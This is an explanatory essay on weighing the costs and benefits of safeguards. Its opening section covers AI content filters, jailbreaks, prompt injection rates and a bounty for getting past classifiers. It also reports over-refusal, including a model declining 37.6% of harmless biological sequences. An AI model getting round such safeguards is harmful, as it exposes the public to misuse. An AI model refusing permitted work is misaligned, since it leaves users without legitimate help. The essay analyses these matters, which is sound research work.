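# How organizations weigh the costs of safety measures against their benefits

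## What a safeguard costs, what it buys and how the two are compared

A safeguard is any measure a company takes to make harm from a product or activity less likely or less severe. Examples include guards on machinery, drug trials and speed limiters on trucks. In artificial intelligence (AI), safeguards include filters on requests and answers, monitors on what a model does with its tools, usage rules, tests before release and, at the extreme, a pause in training or sales. Every safeguard has a cost, so companies have to judge how much protection is worth its cost, and judge again whenever the product, its users or its competitors change.

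Filters raise most of the issues because they run on every request. Developers use them because training a language model to refuse dangerous requests does not work reliably. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) cites experiments in which simple jailbreaks, attacks that get a forbidden answer out of a model, succeeded every time against a dozen leading models with such training. The filter is a classifier, a small automated system that runs beside the main model, scores requests or answers, and flags those that look harmful. In a common design, a fast classifier screens all traffic, and a slower, more accurate one judges whatever the first one flags. If both flag a request, the system either refuses it or uses a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead. Anthropic uses fallbacks in Claude Fable 5, its public model of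 June 2026. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, some questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

### The costs

The costs of an AI safeguard fall into roughly seven kinds.

| Cost | Who notices | How soon | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute overhead | Engineers, finance staff | The same day | Share of computing, or dollars |
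| Latency | Users, engineers | At once | Milliseconds or seconds |
| False positives | The user, then support and sales staff | At once, with complaints in days | Share of exchanges, sessions or users |
| Alignment tax | Researchers | Weeks, when they test a new version | Points on a benchmark |
| Staff | Finance staff | Every month | Salaries and fees |
| Delay | Executives, investors | Days to a quarter | Days or weeks |
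| Forgone revenue | Sales and finance staff | A quarter or longer | Dollars, by estimate |

Compute overhead is the extra computing a safeguard uses, as a share of what the protected system uses. Engineers can measure it on their own systems, but companies do not always publish it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company extended monitoring to all tool use in the model's external deployment "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

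Latency is the delay before a user receives an answer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa measured the speed of a small model, of the size developers use for screening, on a current NVIDIA processor. At that speed, one verdict takes about 27 milliseconds and four checks on a long answer take 107, which is short compared with the time it takes to write the answer. Their company designs a chip to make such checks faster, so they have a reason to emphasize the delay. Users notice it when the system withholds the whole answer until a check ends. OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner in those cases in its guide for developers, *Safety checks*. In *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, it tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

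A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard flags or blocks. Over-refusal occurs when the model itself declines a request it could have answered safely. Users notice both immediately, and some complain in public. When Fable 5 came out, users protested against hidden limits that Anthropic had placed on work to develop frontier language models. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By early September, Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards because customers were concerned about refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

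The alignment tax, which is the performance a model loses through safety training, may be small. OpenAI reported in 2025 that safe completion, which trains a model to give the most useful answer it safely can, made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful than training on refusals did. But both methods are kinds of safety training, so to measure the tax, researchers would need to compare the model with a version that had none.

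Staff costs are salaries plus payments to outsiders who test the system. For example, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company paid $55,000 in prizes to four people who got past its classifiers in a public trial.

People who have never used a product can still see when its release is delayed. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that OpenAI started with trusted cybersecurity organizations rather than opening all of Astra's abilities to every user at once. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look out for safeguards that slow releases or limit what Anthropic can charge for. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts could come to see Anthropic as slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger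 chatbot first.

Forgone revenue, the income a company would have earned without the safeguard, is the hardest of these costs to estimate. Anthropic at first required customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to check for misuse, and some customers disliked this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention, unpopular models, an impressive rival and perhaps the season as reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. The total doesn't show how much revenue the retention rule cost. Usage rules can also reduce revenue. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned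 investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases.

### The benefits

| Benefit | Who notices | How soon | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that did not happen | Nobody directly | Never | Probability times loss |
| Blocked attacks | Safety staff | The same day | Number blocked, or success rate in tests |
| Lawsuits, fines and claims avoided | Lawyers, insurers | Years | Dollars, by estimate |
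| Customers' trust | Sales staff | Quarters | Contracts |
| Permission to release a stronger model | Executives | At release | Weeks saved |

Some benefits of safeguards are easy to see. Large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the company may release a model with dangerous knowledge only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An executive who wants to release such a model therefore has an immediate use for a good classifier as a safeguard.

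Tests also measure part of the protection. OpenAI has tested its models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will process. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite OpenAI's estimate that 8.5% of such attacks succeeded against Astra within fifteen attempts, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. This is a real improvement, but it was measured in a test, and it reflects better training as well as better filters. To estimate the harm avoided, someone would also have to know how many people try such attacks outside tests, how many of them could do damage with what they got, and how much damage they could do. A count of blocked requests doesn't measure harm avoided either, since most people who ask a chatbot about nerve agents are not going to make one.

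The largest possible benefits of safeguards are the worst documented. Anthropic told prospective investors, in a passage Nolan quotes, that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the loss would also fall on people with no stake in the company. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders but said little about dangers to everyone else.

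A trade-off has asymmetric visibility when one side is measured and reported and the other is not. The two tables suggest that this is mostly, but not entirely, true of AI safeguards. Some costs are also hard to see. Forgone revenue, like prevented harm, is an estimate of something that did not happen, and a user who gives up after a refusal without complaining leaves little trace. But most costs have an owner inside the company, a unit of measurement and a date, while prevented harm, the main benefit, has none of these.

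### Expected loss and the break-even point

The standard way to put the two sides in one unit is expected loss: the probability of a loss over some period, multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year. A safeguard that lowers the probability from *p*₀ to *p*₁ pays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*,

where *L* is the loss and *C* is everything the safeguard costs in a year, refused customers and late releases included. Dividing *C* by *L* gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in probability that makes the safeguard worth its cost.

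A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and protects against a $10 billion loss breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that loss by 0.5 percentage points (50 million divided by 10 billion). A cut from 2% to 1.5% is just enough. If the probability starts at 1%, the safeguard has to halve it, and if it starts at 0.3%, even eliminating the risk would not justify the price.

The sum is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If the loss would be $100 billion, the safeguard needs to cut its probability by only 0.05 percentage points to break even. If the loss would be $1 billion, the safeguard needs to cut it by 5 points. A company also can't easily check afterwards whether it got the half-point reduction it paid for, because even a long run of years without a loss would hardly distinguish a 1.5% risk from a 2% one.

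The result also depends on whose loss goes into the formula. Suppose the accident would do $10 billion of damage but the company would pay for only $1 billion of it, because the rest would fall on strangers who could not sue or would exceed what the company owns. The break-even reduction is still 0.5 points for society, but it is 5 points for the company, so a manager who correctly does the arithmetic for the company will turn down a safeguard that the public would want. Corporate law can reduce this difference a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states that it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of those its conduct materially affects. The law does not specify how much weight each should get.

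In public, AI companies mostly describe the comparison in words rather than numbers. Anthropic, for example, says its policy is to use safeguards "proportional to the identified risks". This is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't define the point at which a safeguard becomes too expensive or a risk too large.

### The arithmetic of false positives

Break-even calculations treat a safeguard as a single purchase, but a classifier makes a separate decision on every exchange (a request and its answer). Because almost all exchanges are harmless, even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless ones.

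A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it therefore blocks 9 or 10 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would block 38,000 harmless exchanges a day and still catch only the same 9 or 10 harmful ones. Both rates are realistic. The higher one, 0.38%, is the rise in refusals that Anthropic measured with an early version of its classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries.

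Five hundred mistakes per success can be justified if each success prevents enough loss. Suppose, again for illustration, that each wrongly blocked exchange costs the company a dollar in lost goodwill. At the lower rate that comes to $5,000 a day, so each harmful exchange the classifier stops has to prevent about $530 of expected loss to justify the mistakes. At the higher rate it has to prevent $4,000. If one harmful exchange in a million would have led to a $10 billion disaster, stopping one is worth $10,000 on average, and the classifier is worth using at either rate. If the chance is one in a hundred million, stopping one is worth $100, and the classifier isn't worth using at either rate. The answer depends on a probability that the company has no direct way to measure, even though it can count every exchange it blocks.

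### Rates per exchange, per session and per user

Companies report false positives in different units, and the choice of unit can change the number a hundredfold. If the classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange makes its mistakes at random, a session of 10 exchanges has about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one. A user who has 10 such sessions in a month has a 4.9% chance of encountering at least one. The company could therefore truthfully report that its safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05% of exchanges or that it affects about one in twenty of these users each month.

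For this reason, published rates are hard to compare. According to Forrester, Anthropic says the fallback triggers in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure uses a different unit from a rate of 0.05% of harmless queries, so the hundredfold difference between the percentages is misleading. At 10 exchanges a session, 5% of sessions is only about 0.5% of exchanges, and the count of fallbacks includes requests that the classifier was right to flag. Relative improvements are even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a cut of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Readers cannot convert either figure into a number of people without the starting rate and its unit.

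A safeguard's mistakes also fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles what it is meant to stop. In the tests in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 declined to process 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6%. They declined 82.8% and 76.4% of the toxin sequences respectively, so Sonnet 5's extra caution added little protection. Suppose that all the false positives in the example above fall on the 1% of users who work in biology. The rate across the service is still 0.05% per exchange, but for those users it is 5%, and more than 99% of them will encounter at least one false positive in a month of 100 exchanges.

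Penalties can also spread from one person to many. According to OpenAI, if a business builds on its models without giving each end user a separate identifier, the whole business may temporarily lose access when OpenAI acts on suspected misuse. OpenAI's records then show one case for the suspicious user, although everyone else at the business has also lost access.

The unit matters as much for the benefit as for the cost. The harm depends on the success rate per attacker, not per attempt. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and an attacker makes fifteen independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 54%. The true figure may be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and a company can ban an account after the third or fourth.

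### Four views and three questions

People disagree about what companies do, and should do, with accounts like these. Some expect safeguards to weaken over time, because managers see the costs every week and almost never see the benefit. Others expect companies to grow more cautious, because the public and regulators see accidents, while nobody counts the useful things that caution prevents. Many engineers argue that better design can reduce the cost of safeguards enough for companies to keep them. Still others think companies should not weigh costs against benefits for rare catastrophes, because nobody knows the probability or the loss well enough, and should instead commit in advance to fixed limits.

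These views differ on three questions. The first is whether companies consider both costs and benefits when they decide, or only the side they have quantified. The second is whether AI companies' safeguards weakened between 2023 and 2026 and, if so, whether that was erosion (a gradual weakening with no finding that the risk had fallen) or a sensible correction of filters that blocked too much. The third is whether regulation, disclosure rules and liability make companies include in their own accounts the losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

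## The view that safeguards weaken because only their costs are seen

People who expect safeguards to weaken draw mostly on research into older industries: ferries, chemical plants, car factories and the space shuttle. They argue that safeguards can weaken without anyone being careless or dishonest. A manager who trims a safeguard sees the saving within weeks. If the trim raised the yearly risk of an accident from 1% to 1.5%, the manager will probably not see an accident that year, because 98.5% of such years pass without one. At the next budget round, the records show a saving and no harm, and the manager is under pressure to save more.

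### Pressure toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

People inside the space have a lot of freedom, because no rulebook covers every situation. They try small variations, which Rasmussen, an engineer who began by designing safety systems for hazardous plants, compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from the financial edge, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the workload edge. Both pressures are steady, and both move the work toward the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen concludes that work will "very likely" migrate there, and that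 an accident may follow if people cross the limit and cannot go back.

Accountants report costs every month and staff feel their workload every day, but people often discover the limit of safe operation only by crossing it. Layers of protection can make that limit even harder to see. Designers of hazardous plants use "defence in depth", which means several barriers against the same accident. When someone breaches one barrier, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. For this reason, Rasmussen expects the barriers to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates. AI developers also layer their safeguards. If engineers loosen a classifier while safety training and account bans still stop most attackers, the only change anyone observes is a welcome fall in false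 positives.

Rasmussen's most detailed example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company took on too many passengers. The company's operations managers set a tight schedule and moved the ship to a port where the crew had to dock differently. Each was trying to run its own part of the business cheaply, and none could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had already used. Rasmussen argues that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

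Rasmussen doubts that a wider safety margin lasts, because people adapt to it by using it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. Rasmussen prefers to find the limit and show it to the people who work near it, since "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Operating close to a known limit may be safer than keeping a large margin that shrinks unnoticed.

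The model explains the direction of movement better than its speed. Rasmussen's diagram has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate whether a plant will reach the limit in two years or fifty.

### Shortcuts and the grace period

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why people keep taking shortcuts even when these hurt their own targets. The title quotes an engineer at a car company. The two management scholars carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries from oil to telecommunications and simulated what they saw.

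In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on the hours people work and on how capable the process is. Maintenance, training and improvement build capability, while wear and outdated procedures erode it. When output falls below target, managers can press people to work more, which the model calls the Work Harder loop, or invest in capability, the Work Smarter loop. Investing in capability has more lasting effects, but it takes months or years and sometimes fails.

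Most managers choose the quick response, and once staff have no spare hours left, they take time from maintenance and training. Repenning and Sterman call this the Shortcuts loop. It works at first because a machine that misses its service keeps running for a while, an interval they call a "grace period". Then capability falls, output drops below target again, and managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance. This feedback, the Reinvestment loop, can also work in a plant's favor, since having few breakdowns leaves time for the maintenance that keeps them rare. In the simulations, working harder improves performance at first but later worsens it, and investing in capability does the reverse.

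Managers in this trap get misleading feedback. Suppose a team falls six hours of work per person short each week, and its manager demands more effort. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and four by quietly dropping maintenance and training. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been slacking, although the pressure added only two hours of effort. When the team's capability declines months later, the manager is unlikely to connect the decline with that decision. Companies also promote people who rescue late projects, so over time more of their senior managers are people who succeeded that way.

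Du Pont, the chemicals company, provides a test of this view, with a comparison group. In 1991 it found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team built a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw the delayed effects of their choices within a few hours. At the plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, the time between pump failures rose by an average of 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the program, the time between failures rose by 5% with each doubling, and costs rose by 7%. The plants were not a random sample, so some of the gap may reflect keener managers. The gains were not secure, because a companywide round of cost cutting then reduced staff and limited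 the program's expansion.

A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers kept going because the game had prepared them for the increase. Pumps eventually ran 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

These cases are mainly about output and cost, not rare catastrophes. Lima had more than 640 pump failures in 1991, so anyone who neglected the pumps soon had repair bills. If managers fall into the trap even when failures are this frequent, they are much less likely to notice that they have weakened a safeguard against something that happens once in a century. Repenning and Sterman did not test this inference from pumps to disasters.

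### Reliability as a dynamic non-event

The organizational psychologist Karl Weick offered an explanation for why good safety work attracts so little notice. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, which drew on air traffic control and NASA, Weick (1987) described reliability as a "dynamic non-event" because people continually make small corrections that keep problems under control, and the result is that nothing happens. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, quote Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's later explanation that "because safe outcomes are constant, there is nothing to pay attention to."

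To an outsider, a control room where nothing has gone wrong for ten years looks the same whether its staff prevented forty accidents or none, so someone looking for savings will conclude that it is overstaffed in both cases.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that nobody can count a non-event, and suggests counting the times when things go right instead. If an operation fails once in 10,000 attempts, there are 9,999 successes to learn from. The benefit may therefore be invisible partly because organizations have chosen not to look at it. They could record how often staff caught a problem and how they responded. A bare count of successes would help less, because it includes the times when everyone was lucky.

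Measuring the benefit may not be enough to preserve a safeguard. Haavik and colleagues describe a children's intensive care unit that gave bedside nurses more training and more authority to make decisions. Death rates fell during the change, and very few nurses left. But the unit's leaders constantly had to protect the new arrangement from the rest of the hospital, and the unit eventually went back to its old ways. A fall in deaths is about as visible as a benefit can be, so the case counts against the idea that safeguards weaken only because their benefits are poorly measured.

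### The space shuttle

The space shuttle is the most cited case. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. In *System Effects*, she attributes both accidents partly to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing bad has followed.

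On *Challenger*, hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. On *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the wing. Both problems had occurred on earlier flights, and both violated the shuttle's specifications. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers examined the first incident of each kind, concluded that the design could tolerate the damage, and let the shuttle fly. Later incidents seemed to confirm this conclusion. The range of damage that earlier flights had survived was like "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation.

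Vaughan gives several reasons why the warnings alarmed no one. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged flight was followed by several undamaged ones, which suggested that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three unusually cold nights, engineers found that gas had burned through to the backup seal, but they thought Florida would rarely be so cold again. Other signals became routine, such as the loss of foam from the tank's bipod ramp, which had happened on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

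NASA lowered its official risk ratings as the problems continued. It moved the booster joint to a less serious category and, in the month before *Challenger*'s last launch, closed the problem in its tracking system. In October 2002, foam from the bipod ramp damaged a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier bipod strikes and twice set a deadline for corrective action that allowed another launch first, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last flight.

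The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy could state the delay in months, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said of the danger, "I had no data to quantify it." The Board found that managers in both cases reversed the usual burden of proof and asked engineers to show that flying was unsafe. Tests that could have shown this had also lacked funding because managers had earlier judged the problem minor.

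The years between the accidents fit the predicted cycle of tightening and loosening. After *Challenger*, NASA stopped shuttle flights for 32 months. It redesigned the joint, set up a new safety office at headquarters and promised to treat the shuttle as experimental. One official estimate put the cost of the recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident. Over the decade before *Columbia*, the program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut safety staff and handed more oversight to contractors. Vaughan writes that the run of successful missions made these cuts seem legitimate. In September 2001, a senior NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five. Less than a year and a half later, *Columbia* broke up, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board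 found that practices from before *Challenger*, such as schedule pressure and a "silent safety program", had returned.

The 87 missions were weaker evidence than they seemed. NASA lost shuttles on two of 113 flights, or about 1.8%. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would still have been about 21%.

Vaughan traces much of the loosening of safeguards to the White House and Congress, which cut NASA's budget after the Cold War while the agency was committed to building a space station. Years without an accident made the cuts easier to defend, but they might have happened anyway. NASA had also formally found that the foam was an acceptable risk, so whether its safeguards eroded depends on how good those findings were. The Board judged the engineering analysis behind them "incomplete and inadequate".

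### Near misses and elections

Experiments can isolate whether quiet periods cause people to take more risk, which accident histories cannot show because too much else changes at the same time. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as a failure averted partly by chance. In one experiment, participants judged a project manager whose space mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. They tended to treat the near miss as a success.

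In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide how much risk to take with a simulated Mars rover. Everyone got the same data on how often the equipment failed, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose riskier options. Since both groups had the same failure data, the paragraph gave those who read it no good reason to think the danger was smaller, but they felt safer.

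Pilots may make a similar mistake about weather. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes a study in which 142 pilots read about other pilots who took off into doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. The stories began identically but ended in a safe landing, a close call in cloud or a crash. The participants then rated the quality of the decision and the risk, neither of which depended on how the flight ended.

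The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less risk when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A company could therefore weaken or strengthen its safeguards after the same incident, depending on how the incident report describes it.

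All of these experiments tested individuals making a few judgments about imaginary cases. They support the psychological step in the argument, but they don't show that organizations with safety departments and written procedures make the same error year after year.

Elections provide evidence from real decisions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on natural disasters, US government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but not for spending on preparedness. Yet they estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Officials therefore have an electoral incentive to fund relief after a disaster rather than preparedness before it, even when preparedness would benefit the public more.

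More recent work challenges the view that voters ignore prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings could be right, since a voter may favor preparedness when asked and still not know, on election day, which official paid for the levee that held. If legislators are simply wrong about voters, underspending would be easier to correct than if voters really ignore prevention.

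### Five quiet years

A simple calculation shows how far a safeguard can weaken before anyone has evidence of it. A hypothetical organization starts with a 1% yearly risk of a $10 billion accident. After each year without an accident, managers cut a safeguard, which saves $50 million a year and multiplies the yearly risk by 1.5.

| Year | Risk that year | Chance of no accident so far | Expected yearly loss added by the latest cut |
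|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 99% | – |
| 2 | 1.5% | 98% | $50 million |
| 3 | 2.3% | 95% | $75 million |
| 4 | 3.4% | 92% | $113 million |
| 5 | 5.1% | 87% | $169 million |
| 6 | 7.6% | 81% | $253 million |

There is an 87% chance of five years in a row without an accident, after which the yearly risk is 7.6%. The first cut breaks even, saving $50 million and adding $50 million of expected loss. The fifth also saves $50 million but adds $250 million of expected loss. The two cuts look identical in the accounts. If the cuts continue, the cumulative chance of an accident passes 50% in the ninth year.

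Five quiet years are almost no evidence that the cuts are harmless. The chance of five quiet years was 87% with the cuts and would have been 95% without them. Suppose a manager starts out thinking it equally likely that the cuts are harmless and that each one raises the risk by half. After five quiet years, that manager should be only 52% confident that they are harmless. People who treat those years as proof of safety are making the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley observed.

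The example depends heavily on an invented number. If each cut raised the risk by a tenth instead of half, five cuts would bring it to 1.6%, and each would save more than it cost. Some safeguards are excessive, and managers are right to trim them. People who expect erosion can accept this. They object that a manager who watches only savings and accidents can't tell a harmless cut from a dangerous one until it is too late.

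### What the view predicts

If this account is right, we would expect organizations under cost pressure to loosen safeguards during quiet periods, without new evidence that the risk has fallen. They would tighten them sharply after an accident and then begin to loosen them again. They would tighten them after a near miss only when people recognize how close they came to an accident.

If this view is right, cuts should also fall first where the benefit is hardest to measure. A company short of money would keep a safeguard whose failure causes trouble within a week and cut one that protects against a rare disaster. It would cut staff who look for slow trends before staff who fix daily breakdowns. Giving managers a good measure of the benefit should slow the cuts, although the intensive care unit case suggests that it won't always stop them.

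It would count against the view if safeguards stayed level or grew through long quiet periods at companies under strong cost pressure, as some people say has happened in older industries, or if companies cut well-measured safeguards as often as unmeasured ones. The view would also lose much of its force if companies usually loosened safeguards only after careful tests had shown that the risk was lower. AI companies' record since 2023 can be used to test the view, but this requires dates and reasons for each change, because a list of loosened rules doesn't show whether companies were responding to lower risk or overlooking the safeguards' benefits.

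### The objection that the cases ended in disaster

Critics of this research object that its best-known cases were studied because they ended in disaster. If 100 organizations made the cuts in the table and another 100 kept their risk at 1%, about 13 of the first group and 5 of the second would have an accident over five years. Investigators would find a series of cuts at all 13 and might conclude that such cuts lead to disaster. But nobody would investigate the other 87 organizations, which made the same cuts and had no accident.

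Investigators may find a trail at the other 5 as well. Rasmussen acknowledges that people never follow rules to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke one. The full title of *Making the Numbers?*, a study of short-term management, refers to "the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster". If pressure for quick results is everywhere and has the effects described, the rarity of accidents needs an explanation.

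Hindsight also makes the benefits of safeguards harder to see. Vaughan warns that after *Columbia*, people looked for everything that had gone wrong with the reforms that followed *Challenger* and lost sight of the mistakes those reforms had prevented. Accident investigators, too, have trouble counting harm that did not happen. The two main accounts of the shuttle are also not independent. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, reports that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares the two accidents, so the agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it seems.

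Defenders of the view can answer part of the objection with evidence from the shuttle program. NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found faults that could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle, such as damaged wiring or a cracked fuel duct. The same managers, with the same budget and schedule, kept flying with eroded seals and falling foam, whose danger was ambiguous. This comparison doesn't depend on choosing an organization that failed, and it fits the prediction that people neglect risks they cannot measure. It is weakened, however, because investigators classified the faults as obvious or ambiguous after they knew which ones had destroyed a shuttle.

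Other evidence avoids the selection problem more completely. Dillon and Tinsley decided who would read about near misses, and Healy and Malhotra studied elections whether or not a catastrophe followed. Du Pont had comparison plants. Some researchers have also studied organizations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organizations keep spare capacity and remain preoccupied with failure during quiet times, so the weakening of safeguards is not inevitable. However, Haavik and colleagues cite an observation that several of the early examples, including carriers, nuclear submarines and nuclear power plants, were naturally buffered against outside pressure. Rasmussen would expect safeguards to last longer in such places.

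These replies make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how common it is. To estimate that, researchers would need dated records of safeguards at many organizations under similar cost pressure, including the ones where nothing went wrong.

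## The view that caution accumulates because only accidents are seen

People who expect caution to accumulate point to drug approval, construction, nuclear power and air travel, where safeguards have grown for decades. They agree that decision-makers respond to what they can see, but argue that the most visible event is often an accident. Its victims are identified, and an inquiry usually examines who allowed it to happen. When a safeguard delays a medicine or blocks useful work, the people who would have benefited seldom find out. An economist writes in Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) that those who died waiting for a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard", and that failing to see it biases decisions toward delay. On this view, officials add rules after accidents and have little reason to remove them later.

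### The two errors in drug approval

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that does not work and has harmful side effects, or by rejecting or delaying a drug that works. For a trial of a given size, a rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. A regulator could avoid ever approving a bad drug by rejecting every drug.

Regulators are more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Patients who fall ill from an approved drug often know which drug they took, so they can sue its maker and ask why officials approved it. The family of someone who died of pancreatic cancer usually can't know whether a drug still in trials would have helped, so they have no particular decision to complain about.

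Trials for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, and enroll enough patients for about an 80% chance of detecting a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that these figures came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and take no account of how severe a disease is. They look instead for the trial that minimizes expected harm to patients. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, that harm is

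*q* × *a* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *R*,

where *q* is the probability that the drug is useless, *a* is the chance of approving a useless drug, and *A* is the harm from doing so. The chance of rejecting a drug that works is *r*, and *R* is the harm from that.

Montazerhodjat and Lo set *q* at one half. They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is death. The side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 and pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer scores 0.05, so approving a useless drug for it is slightly worse than rejecting a good one.

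*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the analysis, puts the best significance threshold for pancreatic cancer between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer it is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lax.

In the 2015 version, the standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied and too lax for the other five: diabetes, chronic kidney disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. These five account for about three-quarters of all cases of the 25 diseases. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the analysis recommends more patients than a standard trial would need for a 90% chance of detecting a good drug. The results therefore support the complaint that regulators are too cautious only for drugs meant for people who will soon die without one.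 This conclusion assumes that half of the drugs tested work. If most of them fail, the best thresholds are stricter.

### Drugs that never reached the market

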